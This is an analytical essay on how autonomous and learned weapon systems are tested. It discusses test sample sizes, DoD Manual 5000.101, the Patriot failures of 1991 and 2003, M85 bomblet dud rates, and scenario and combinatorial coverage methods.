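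The team would have to fly about every 2 degrees, or 30 times, to be sure of catching a fault confined to a 2-degree band somewhere between 0 and 60 degrees. If the fault also required an equally narrow range of viewing angles, the grid would grow to 900 flights, and a third such factor would make it 27,000. Repeating a flight in the same conditions would not help find the band. When testing learned decisions, testers usually gain more by spreading a fixed number of flights over more conditions. Combinatorial coverage methods do this systematically.

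Average performance can still change gradually when individual decisions do not. In Shaya's experiments with radar images, average recognition accuracy fell as the gap between the training and test angles widened. A designed experiment could estimate such a trend from a few angles. A commander could use the results to estimate how many launchers the drone will find at dusk, but not to rule out a small set of conditions in which the drone reliably attacks trucks.

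Testers can learn more by recording the drone's scores as well as its decisions. Ten trucks that score about 0.20 are more reassuring than ten that score 0.79, even though the drone attacks neither group. But scores can give false reassurance, as KataGo's confident estimates did in the games it lost.

The test community has acknowledged that it lacks a good rule for deciding how large such trials should be. *How Much Testing is Enough?* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) reviewed what defence testers had learned about that question since a symposium in 1994. It was written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supplied analysts to DOT&E. The paper rated progress as "substantial" in the use of statistics, in simulation and in combining data from different kinds of test, but "minimal" for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

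### Manual 5000.101

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, is the Pentagon's main attempt to adapt operational testing to learned software. It notes that AI models often depend strongly on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. It also warns that retraining a model on the same data may produce a different model.

The manual divides data into four sets. Developers use the training set to teach the model and a validation set from the same source to adjust its settings. They share a test set with the testers, so both groups measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep an independent test set to themselves, and it must contain no examples from the other three.

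For the drone, the first three sets might all contain images of farmland in summer. The independent set would include some similar images, but the manual also requires "out-of-distribution" samples, new kinds of example that show how well the model performs when conditions change. These might be images of the same vehicles in snow, in a port or through a scratched lens. Testers who follow this rule might find a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, like the one Shaya found, before the weapon reaches a crew.

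But someone has to choose the unfamiliar examples, so a novel condition such as the crane trucks will be missing from the independent set too, even if testers guard it carefully. The set also becomes less independent each time developers change the model in response to the results. The manual offers a partial remedy by allowing testers to enlarge the set over time.

Testers can judge whether they have enough data by measuring how much the test set differs from the training set and how closely it matches the battlefield. The manual sets no minimum number of examples or confidence level, but it requires tests against deliberate attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data. Test organisations must also record unexpected outcomes, support monitoring of fielded systems and make it possible to detect when incoming data have changed.

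The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's camera software does. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards. For example, it would not cover a drone that had learned to dodge gunfire over millions of simulated flights. Directive 3000.09 would still require rigorous testing of that drone, but the testers would have no equivalent instructions. The manual says it will be updated when procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

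That update does not appear to have been published. In July 2026 the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave the manual's original date and recorded no changes. A separate guidebook on earlier stages of testing, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends involving testers from the start of development, because developers keep refining a learned model and each refinement needs evaluation.

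### Uncrewed boats and jets

Recent trials have exposed faults in much more basic functions than target recognition. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, an autonomous vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

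These details come from a Reuters investigation that Dawn carried as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The collision is well documented, because Reuters obtained videos and checked them against the landscape, the boat's markings and two sources. The cause is less certain, because the only account comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge. That person blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat builders declined to comment.

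If that account is right, tests of each company's software on its own could easily have missed the fault, because it lay in the connection between them. Trials of the complete system are the best way to find such problems. But Reuters did not say how many hours or missions the boats had completed, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from the two accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

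On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the uncrewed jets, crashed shortly after take-off. The aircraft was destroyed, but nobody was injured. According to the manufacturer's statement, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the fault was in a newly designed high-performance autopilot. Test flights resumed on 21 May after a safety review and software changes.

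Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force defended the programme's pace. He told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He meant taking more chances during development so that forces in the field get useful aircraft sooner. The argument is reasonable for an uncrewed prototype over a desert. The programme lost an aircraft but no pilot. The crash also exposed a fault that might otherwise have appeared in service, and it delayed flying by only about six weeks.

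The approach works for faults that appear early and obviously. A miscalculated centre of gravity, for example, affects ordinary flying and can cause a crash that nobody would overlook. But a tendency to mistake one kind of civilian aircraft for a fighter might not appear at all in a trial against digital targets. If the trial missed such a fault, fielding the system sooner would move the risk from the test range to the people near the battlefield.

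### Cuts to the test office

DOT&E is partly responsible for deciding whether a trial was adequate. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat, and made it independent of the services whose weapons it assesses. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law.

Military Times (2026) reports that the order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and argued that the changes would improve the forces' lethality, readiness and efficiency. In a speech that November about buying weapons faster, he made a case similar to Helfrich's, saying that the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations.

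The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results in June 2026. Staffing had partly recovered by January, to 45 civilian posts (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). The number of weapons programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled. DOT&E removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

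The shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts, and nearly four at the beginning of 2026. The officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, some in fields where they lacked expertise. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts, and it found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

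Two of the losses matter particularly for autonomous weapons. Officials described gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that autonomous drones are meant to survive. The office also wrote Manual 5000.101 and would presumably have to write the missing procedures for reinforcement learning, but the reorganisation abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

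Many new weapons may receive little attention from the test office. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 projects in the Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for developing and fielding equipment. Officials in the test office worried that the services could use this route to avoid testing that the law would otherwise require.

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. Readers now need a military access card to see them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said it did this because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

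Published test results can help an enemy, for example by revealing which jammer defeats a drone. But foreign governments had years to copy the old reports, so withdrawing them now offers limited protection. Critics also argue that the withdrawal is illegal. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth pointing out that the law requires an unclassified version of each report, with no restrictions on its distribution.

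The reports were one of the public's two main sources of unclassified information about major weapons programmes. The other is a yearly GAO assessment. To check a claim about a weapon's reliability, an outsider needs the number of trials, the number of failures and the conditions of each test. With the reports behind a login, independent statisticians and the public, both at home and in allied countries, will often have to rely on announcements of successful shots, which seldom include the number of failures.

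## Weapons that passed testing and failed in use

Investigators sometimes publish more about a weapon after it fails in war than testers did before the army fielded it. Official reports describe two different failures of the Patriot air defence system, in 1991 and 2003. Another investigation compared the failure rate of the M85 artillery bomblet on a test range with its failure rate in Lebanon. Neither weapon used machine learning, so the quirks of image recognition cannot explain these failures.

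### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot battery fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

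The Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They also expected crews to move often to avoid detection, running the system for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, and the Scuds flew at about 3,750 miles an hour. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how a rounding error grew large enough to matter under these conditions.

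When the radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be a moment later. It then processes radar signals only from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moves the gate away from the target.

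The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds. Binary numbers cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third exactly, and the computer kept only 24 bits. Each tenth of a second came out about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. After 100 hours, the total error was

100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

At 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second, a Scud travels 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives a larger shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. By either figure, the gate was far from the missile. Israeli data had shown the gate shifting 20% after eight hours. The Patriot loses its target at a 50% shift, which it would reach after about 20 hours because the error grows steadily.

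| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate in GAO's table (metres) | Shift as a percentage, at the Israeli rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

More tests of the use the designers expected would not have caught this fault. Suppose testers had run the system 1,000 times for four hours, with a simulated Scud at the end of each run. The gate would have shifted by only 10%, and every trial could have succeeded. By the rule of three, they could then have claimed a failure rate of at most 0.3% for four-hour runs, but that figure would not have applied to four-day runs. A single 24-hour run with a Scud at the end would have exposed the fault, because the same program makes the same error every time. The only endurance test GAO mentions took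 place after the attack.

Field data revealed the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had connected data recorders to their Patriots, while American commanders had refused to, fearing the recorders might shut the system down. The Army office responsible for the Patriot received the Israeli data on 11 February. Its officials assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time, but they released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Nobody had used the data to work out the 20-hour limit. Crews could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

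The Army had noticed a fault in service and reprogrammed the weapon within five days, much as is now expected under Directive 3000.09. This quick response did not help at Dhahran, because the warning was vague and the corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on its way back to an aircraft carrier.

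A Patriot's computer uses successive radar readings to work out an object's altitude, speed and direction, and classifies it as an aircraft or as one of several kinds of missile. It also sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew sees the results as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

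*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that Safeguard's logic suited its mission but was a poor fit for the lower, more cluttered airspace the Patriot defends, where a wrong classification is much more likely.

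The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such missiles in self-defence. According to The Register (2004), a British defence ministry report linked the accident to a failure of the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) system. The report also described the American crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

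Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire by itself. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker picked up the F/A-18. The Army had had at most ten days to test the standby procedure, which was introduced after one shootdown and contributed to the next.

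The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls:

- The IFF equipment performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air defence systems shared too little information. A battery could be "very much alone", because its main link was to its battalion headquarters and even that was sometimes weak.
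- The Patriot's procedures and software suited a heavy missile attack better than the war it was in. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The third shortfall arose partly because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system recognised every real missile but also mistook a friendly aircraft for one on 1 sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of the missiles it reported would be friendly aircraft. In an attack by 900 missiles, the same four false alarms would make up less than 1% of the total. It would therefore be reckless to trust the software in this campaign, even if trusting the same software in the larger attack would be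 sensible.

The apparent failure rate depends just as much on the unit of measurement. Two of eleven engagements, or 18%, were friendly-fire shootdowns, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Per coalition sortie, the rate was about 1 in 20,000. To show by direct testing that the rate was no higher than that, the Army would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights past its batteries without a shootdown, nearly one and a half times the number flown in the whole campaign.

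But testers could find the problem without measuring the rate. Hawley writes that similar incidents had occurred in operational tests after the 1991 war, and that near misses were reported during it. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft. The Army would probably have ignored further warnings from tests of the same kind.

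Crews could in theory have overruled the computer. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within seconds. The Army has since changed the training and added checks before firing, but Hawley reports that such incidents still occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events depart from the script.

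### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is a bomblet that Israel developed for artillery shells. It makes no decisions, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it is useful here because investigators have estimated its failure rate both on a test range and after a war, which is seldom possible.

A typical shell carries 49 bomblets and releases them several hundred metres above the ground. The shell's spin and a ribbon on each bomblet arm the fuze, and the bomblet should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a self-destruct device should set it off seconds later. Duds, the bomblets that fail both ways, can kill people long afterwards. On 5 April 2007, a buried M85 bomblet killed a woman working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata.

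Norway tested its own stock of M85 bomblets in 2006 by firing 192 shells at a flat gravel range, where sensors recorded every explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 were duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares this result with findings from southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s in the 2006 war.

Israel did not say how many shells it had fired or where, so the researchers estimated the number at each site from empty casings, base sections and craters. They multiplied it by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. To count the duds, a clearance team searched each site by eye and with metal detectors, down to a depth of 20 centimetres, and the researchers added those that the Lebanese army had removed from known positions. They left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered the estimated failure rate. At one site, including them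 would have raised it from 12% to 25%.

| Where | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, lower propellant charge | 128 | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norway, higher propellant charge | 64 | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, site 804 | 4 | 196 | 19 | 9.7% |
| Lebanon, site 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.6% |
| Lebanon, site 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three Lebanese sites together give 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or 10.7%, nearly ten times the Norwegian rate.

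The clearest weakness in this comparison is the choice of sites, as King and colleagues acknowledge. Clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds, so the sample excluded any shell that left none. If 1.11% of bomblets fail independently, 58% of shells leave no duds. Counting only the rest raises the apparent failure rate to about 2.6%, which is still only a quarter of what the researchers found. The bias could be larger if duds cluster in particular shells, which is plausible because all 49 bomblets in a shell share the same charge and spin.

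The sample was also very small, with eight shells across three sites. Researchers examined three other areas but could not reliably count the shells there. At a further site, the Mines Advisory Group, a clearance organisation, estimated a failure rate of only 1.5–3%, though it expected a fuller search to find more duds. The figure of about 10% is a rough estimate for a few places, not an average for the war. Miscounting shells is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since at a 1% failure rate it would have taken about 86 shells, not eight, to leave the duds found at the three sites.

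The report also had a political purpose. Norwegian People's Aid, which published *M85* in 2007, clears unexploded weapons and supports the ban on cluster munitions that governments were then negotiating. It re-released the report in September 2025, after Lithuania had withdrawn from the resulting treaty, to rebut claims that newer bomblets had solved the problem. The manufacturer had an interest in a low figure, and the "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% it quoted counts only duds that are fully armed. Unarmed duds can also explode, as 18 of 93 M85 duds did when Norwegian researchers put them in cement mixers to imitate rough handling.

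Nobody has fully explained the tenfold difference. The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard and stony, as on the test range, and the gun crews were professionals working under little pressure. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, but King and colleagues doubt that age had much effect. The propellant charge is a more likely contributor. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, and fast-spinning bomblets can damage one another's fuzes as they leave the shell. In Norway, the failure rate rose by more than half from the smaller to the larger of the two charges tested. Israeli guns could fire with more force than the Norwegian ones, but the charge they used in Lebanon is unknown.

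If bomblets fail independently, the 2006 Norwegian test already put the failure rate at that test range, with those charges, between about 0.9% and 1.3%. Repeating the test with another 9,408 bomblets would have narrowed that interval but not moved it towards the 10% seen in use.

The test also provided little evidence about the self-destruct device. The hard gravel set off nearly every armed bomblet on impact, so only 35 of the devices had to work, and 9 of them failed. In Lebanon, about half the duds were fully armed, so both the main fuze and the self-destruct device had failed on roughly 5% of bomblets. Either the device worked about three times in four, as in Norway, and the main fuze failed on about a fifth of all bomblets, or the device performed much worse than in the test. Both mechanisms use the same detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both.

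Backup systems on autonomous weapons can also go largely untested. Suppose a drone has a rule that makes it break off its attack when its camera fails. If the camera fails on only 2 of 500 test flights, the team has tested the rule only twice.

### Failures without a denominator

In all three cases, investigators started with a known failure. Tests may have predicted the performance of many other weapons quite well, but an army has little reason to commission a report on a weapon that worked as expected. Case reports therefore cannot show how often a good test record is misleading. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development and procurement contribute to military accidents, supports its theory with three accidents and one set of software upgrades. Cases like these can show how a flaw leads to an accident, but not how many systems with the same flaw never have an accident.

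The selection of published cases can also hide failures. The barracks at Dhahran and the two aircraft belonged to the coalition, which knew about its losses and had strong reasons to investigate them. If a drone destroys a farm truck behind enemy lines, the military that launched it may never learn of the mistake. The published cases could therefore make weapons in general look less reliable than they are, while understating the harm they do to outsiders.

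Counts of successes would help, but they can also be unreliable. After the 1991 war, the Patriot's project manager claimed that it had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it. The record from 2003 is better, with the Defense Science Board judging eight of the nine engagements with enemy missiles to be successes and the ninth a probable one. Even nine successes out of nine would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence. The board also noted that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds, did not break up in flight.

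Investigators also often lack the data to establish causes. The American Patriots used in 1991 had no built-in recorders, and the board wrote that there was often too little information to determine exactly why the 2003 shootdowns happened. A report may then present the most plausible sequence of events as the only possible one.

The missing test looks obvious once people know how a weapon failed. Anyone who has read about Dhahran would run an air defence system for several days before approving it. But a test team in the 1980s would have had to pick continuous running from a long list of possible problems, including heat, dust, power cuts and damaged cables, without knowing which would matter. A fair judgement of that team would depend on what else was on its list and what each test would have cost.

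Hawley saw this bias in the Army's inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown. The board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, on the grounds that he could have stopped the engagement after the missile was launched. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained it to do and probably did not know that it had fired at an aircraft.

Warnings written before an accident are better evidence that someone could have foreseen it. The Israeli data of February 1991 are one example, and Hawley's 1992 paper on the dangers of automating air defence is another. A member of the 2003 investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Even this evidence is selective, because people seldom go back to warnings about accidents that never happened. Hawley claims only that specialists in his field can predict the kinds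 of error an automated system will produce. He says they are very poor at predicting how many errors will occur or when.

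## Choosing test scenarios and measuring their coverage

If specialists can predict the kinds of error a system will make, they can list them and test for each one. Scenario-based testing does this systematically. A scenario describes the actors, setting and course of events of a situation in which testers try out a system. The team testing the imaginary drone lists awkward situations and sets them up on a range or in a simulator, rather than flying the drone until one happens to arise.

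Makers of driverless cars have done the most to develop scenario-based testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the industry largely resists proving safety by miles driven, because of the cost and risk, and favours testing in chosen scenarios.

### From a situation to a test

The team first limits the scenarios to the operating envelope, because no one has claimed that the drone works outside it. The team then takes common situations from recordings of earlier flights, and situations that have already caused trouble from reports of accidents and near misses. Experts find more by asking what could make each part of the system fail.

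"A launcher stands beside a road with farm traffic" is still too vague to test. Engineers turn it into a "logical scenario" by listing the quantities that can vary and giving each a range. The drone might fly at 100 to 400 metres, with the sun 5 to 60 degrees above the horizon, up to six trucks on the road, and 5 to 50 metres between the launcher and the nearest truck. Picking one value from each range, such as 250 metres, 31 degrees, two trucks and 12 metres, gives a "concrete scenario" that a team can run. The ranges contain far more concrete scenarios than anyone could run, so testers pick some at random, on a grid, or with a program that searches for the hardest cases.

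Before the test, the team decides what counts as a pass. Here the drone might pass only if it attacks the launcher. The log should also record the type of any failure, distinguishing an attack on a truck from a missed launcher. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a driverless car must intervene to stay safe. They found that records which omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

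The last step is to estimate how often each scenario will occur in use. Testers need these estimates to turn test results into a failure rate, but they often neglect this step.

### Two standards for cars

The car industry has written much of this method into two standards. *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022) deals with vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. In one example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the "triggering condition", and the system's poor perception is a "performance insufficiency". The standard also covers gaps in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. The crane trucks would be a gap of this kind in the drone's specification.

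ISO 21448 treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately, and chosen scenarios do not entirely replace exposure. It includes a formula for how far a car must drive without hazardous behaviour:

distance = −ln α / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour, and α is the accepted chance of passing a car that only just exceeds it. If A is one event per million kilometres and α is 5%, the distance is about 3 million kilometres, which is the rule of three again. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds the condition that the test drives must sufficiently cover both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Testers can argue from their choice of routes that the drives meet this condition, but they cannot check coverage of the unknown scenarios because no list of them exists.

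Five months later, ISO (2022) published a companion standard on choosing scenarios, ISO 34502. Engineers first set test objectives. An objective can be a rate, such as passing on a wrongly perceived object less than once in a given number of hours, or a comparison, such as preventing every accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. They then define the range of relevant scenarios and look for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. They combine these into critical scenarios, derive concrete tests, assign each test to a suitable platform, run them and evaluate the results. The standard's annexes group critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in traffic, perception or control of the vehicle. For the drone, the corresponding difficulties might be other vehicles near the launcher, glare and smoke, and gusts of wind.

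ISO 34502 covers the general physical limits of sensors but leaves the weaknesses of a particular design to separate analysis. A regulator can therefore reuse one catalogue of scenarios for many makes of car. But the catalogue would probably omit a truck lit by the sun at exactly 32 degrees if that angle causes errors in only one version of one network.

ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways. Neither document deals with cybersecurity, though ISO 34502 allows engineers to test an attack as a scenario if security analysts have identified it, such as putting misleading stickers on traffic signs. An army that adopted the method would have to make such attacks a main part of its scenario catalogue, because deception is routine in war.

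### Covering combinations

Even a short list of factors produces too many scenarios to test. Suppose the team describes each drone flight by ten factors: light, season, ground cover, wind, jamming, height, direction of approach, type of launcher, camouflage and nearby traffic. With four levels for each factor, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. It lists many factors for weather and terrain alone, and adds bystanders, wildlife, friendly forces and the enemy's possible actions. The estimate is plausible, since 15 factors with four levels each give about 1.07 billion combinations, and 20 give about 1.1 trillion.

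In combinatorial testing, the team tests every pair of levels from different factors together at least once, rather than testing every complete combination. The ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each flight covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors.

At least 16 tests are necessary, because any two factors have 16 combinations of levels. With ten factors, 16 tests are not enough. A 16-test plan would include each combination of two factors' levels exactly once, so no two tests could match on more than one factor. Each level would appear in four tests, so the first test would match three others on each factor. Those three would have to be different tests for each factor, which would require 30 other tests, and only 15 remain. In practice, a plan for ten factors needs perhaps 25 or 30 tests, about as many as the 32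 flights in the experiment described earlier.

The same approach extends to combinations of three or more factors.

| Factors taken together | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at the very least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations that a test set includes. Valid combinations exclude impossible ones, such as full sunlight at midnight. A coverage score means little unless it is reported with the number of factors in each combination. Fifty flights with factor levels chosen at random would cover about 96% of two-factor combinations, just over half of three-factor combinations, and about 1% of six-factor combinations.

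A pairwise plan is meant to reveal failures that depend on a particular pair of conditions, such as jamming at dusk, whereas a designed experiment estimates how much each factor affects average performance. The plan is certain to reveal such a failure only if the pair causes it every time. If jamming at dusk defeats the drone half the time, a single flight may not reveal the problem.

### How many factors a failure needs

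Full coverage of pairs is less reassuring the more failures there are that need three or more factors. Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, investigated how many factors it takes to cause a failure. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. In an example from Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of a web server's failures, and combinations of two values caused about another 30%. Across several kinds of software, two factors were enough to trigger between 70% and 95% of failures, according to The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software*. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six factors.

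These results come from real software in several fields, including medical devices, browsers and databases, but they are examples and don't establish a general law. NIST's page *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". A failure that needs seven conditions at once also tends to be rare, so it is less likely to appear in a collection of reported failures. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, points out in a tutorial on the method that testing and ordinary use remove the simple faults first. The faults left in a well-tested system may therefore involve more factors than the average suggests. In slides for a 2012 NASA workshop, Kuhn calls pairwise testing "not enough" and asks for more empirical work.

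The results also depend on which values testers choose for each factor. In an example from NIST, a fault occurs when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A team that tests volumes of 3, 5, 10 and 20 can cover every pair of its chosen values and never trigger the fault. Tests could likewise miss the truck that confuses the drone only in a narrow band of sun angles if none of the chosen angles falls within that band.

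The NIST studies provide no evidence that six is also the limit for learned software, such as a neural network. In ordinary programs, a likely reason for the pattern is that programmers write decisions as short conditions, like the one about altitude and volume, and few of these mention more than a handful of variables. A network that scores camera images contains no such conditions for recognising a truck. Its score depends on thousands of pixels together, and no programmer decided how to combine them. A small number of factors may still explain many of the network's failures if they are broad ones, such as dusk or snow, that each change much of the image.

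Some evidence suggests that combinatorial coverage is useful in machine learning. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports a finding by Lanus and colleagues that datasets covering more combinations produced better models. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised its application to deep learning. Evidence that broader training data produce a better model does not show that few failures remain undiscovered after testing reaches a full coverage score.

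### Coverage inside a neural network

Software testers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. The Pentagon guidebook warns that this measure does not necessarily show whether a whole autonomous system has been tested adequately. It is especially uninformative for a neural network, which typically runs the same code on every image and can therefore reach full coverage with a single photograph.

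In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as an alternative, in a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron, one of the network's calculating units, counts as covered if at least one test image raises its output above a chosen threshold. If the drone's network has 10,000 neurons and the test images activate 9,000 of them, coverage is 90%. Pei and colleagues reasoned that inactive neurons, like lines of code that never run, might produce behaviour the tests had missed. Testers could then search for images that activate those neurons.

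Later experiments cast doubt on this. Zenan Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that, among natural images, the number of errors a test set exposed was not strongly correlated with its coverage of the network. They suggested that earlier successes came from searching for images crafted to fool the network, not from coverage. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images using a method that also rewarded higher neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to tests that exposed fewer defects, used images that were less natural and biased the network's output more strongly towards particular answers.

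One reason may be that neurons share a network's work more than lines of code share a program's. The same neurons contribute to many different decisions, so activating each one once shows little about how they behave together. A team could also raise the drone's score with images of random noise, which would not test how the drone handles farm trucks. Neuron coverage may still help developers find inputs worth examining, but these experiments give a commander no reason to treat a high score as evidence of reliability.

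### Factors missing from the list

Coverage measures only the factors that someone listed. Suppose the drone team covers all 720 pairs and reports a score of 100%. An engineer then suggests an eleventh factor, machinery near the target, with four levels: none, a crane truck, an excavator and a combine harvester. There are now 880 pairs to cover. The existing tests were all run without machinery and include 760 of them, so the score falls to 86%, although neither the drone nor the tests have changed. That score still sounds respectable, even though the tests include none of the three machines.

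A test plan for the Patriot that left out continuous running time as a factor would have missed the clock error at Dhahran, no matter how many combinations of other factors it covered.

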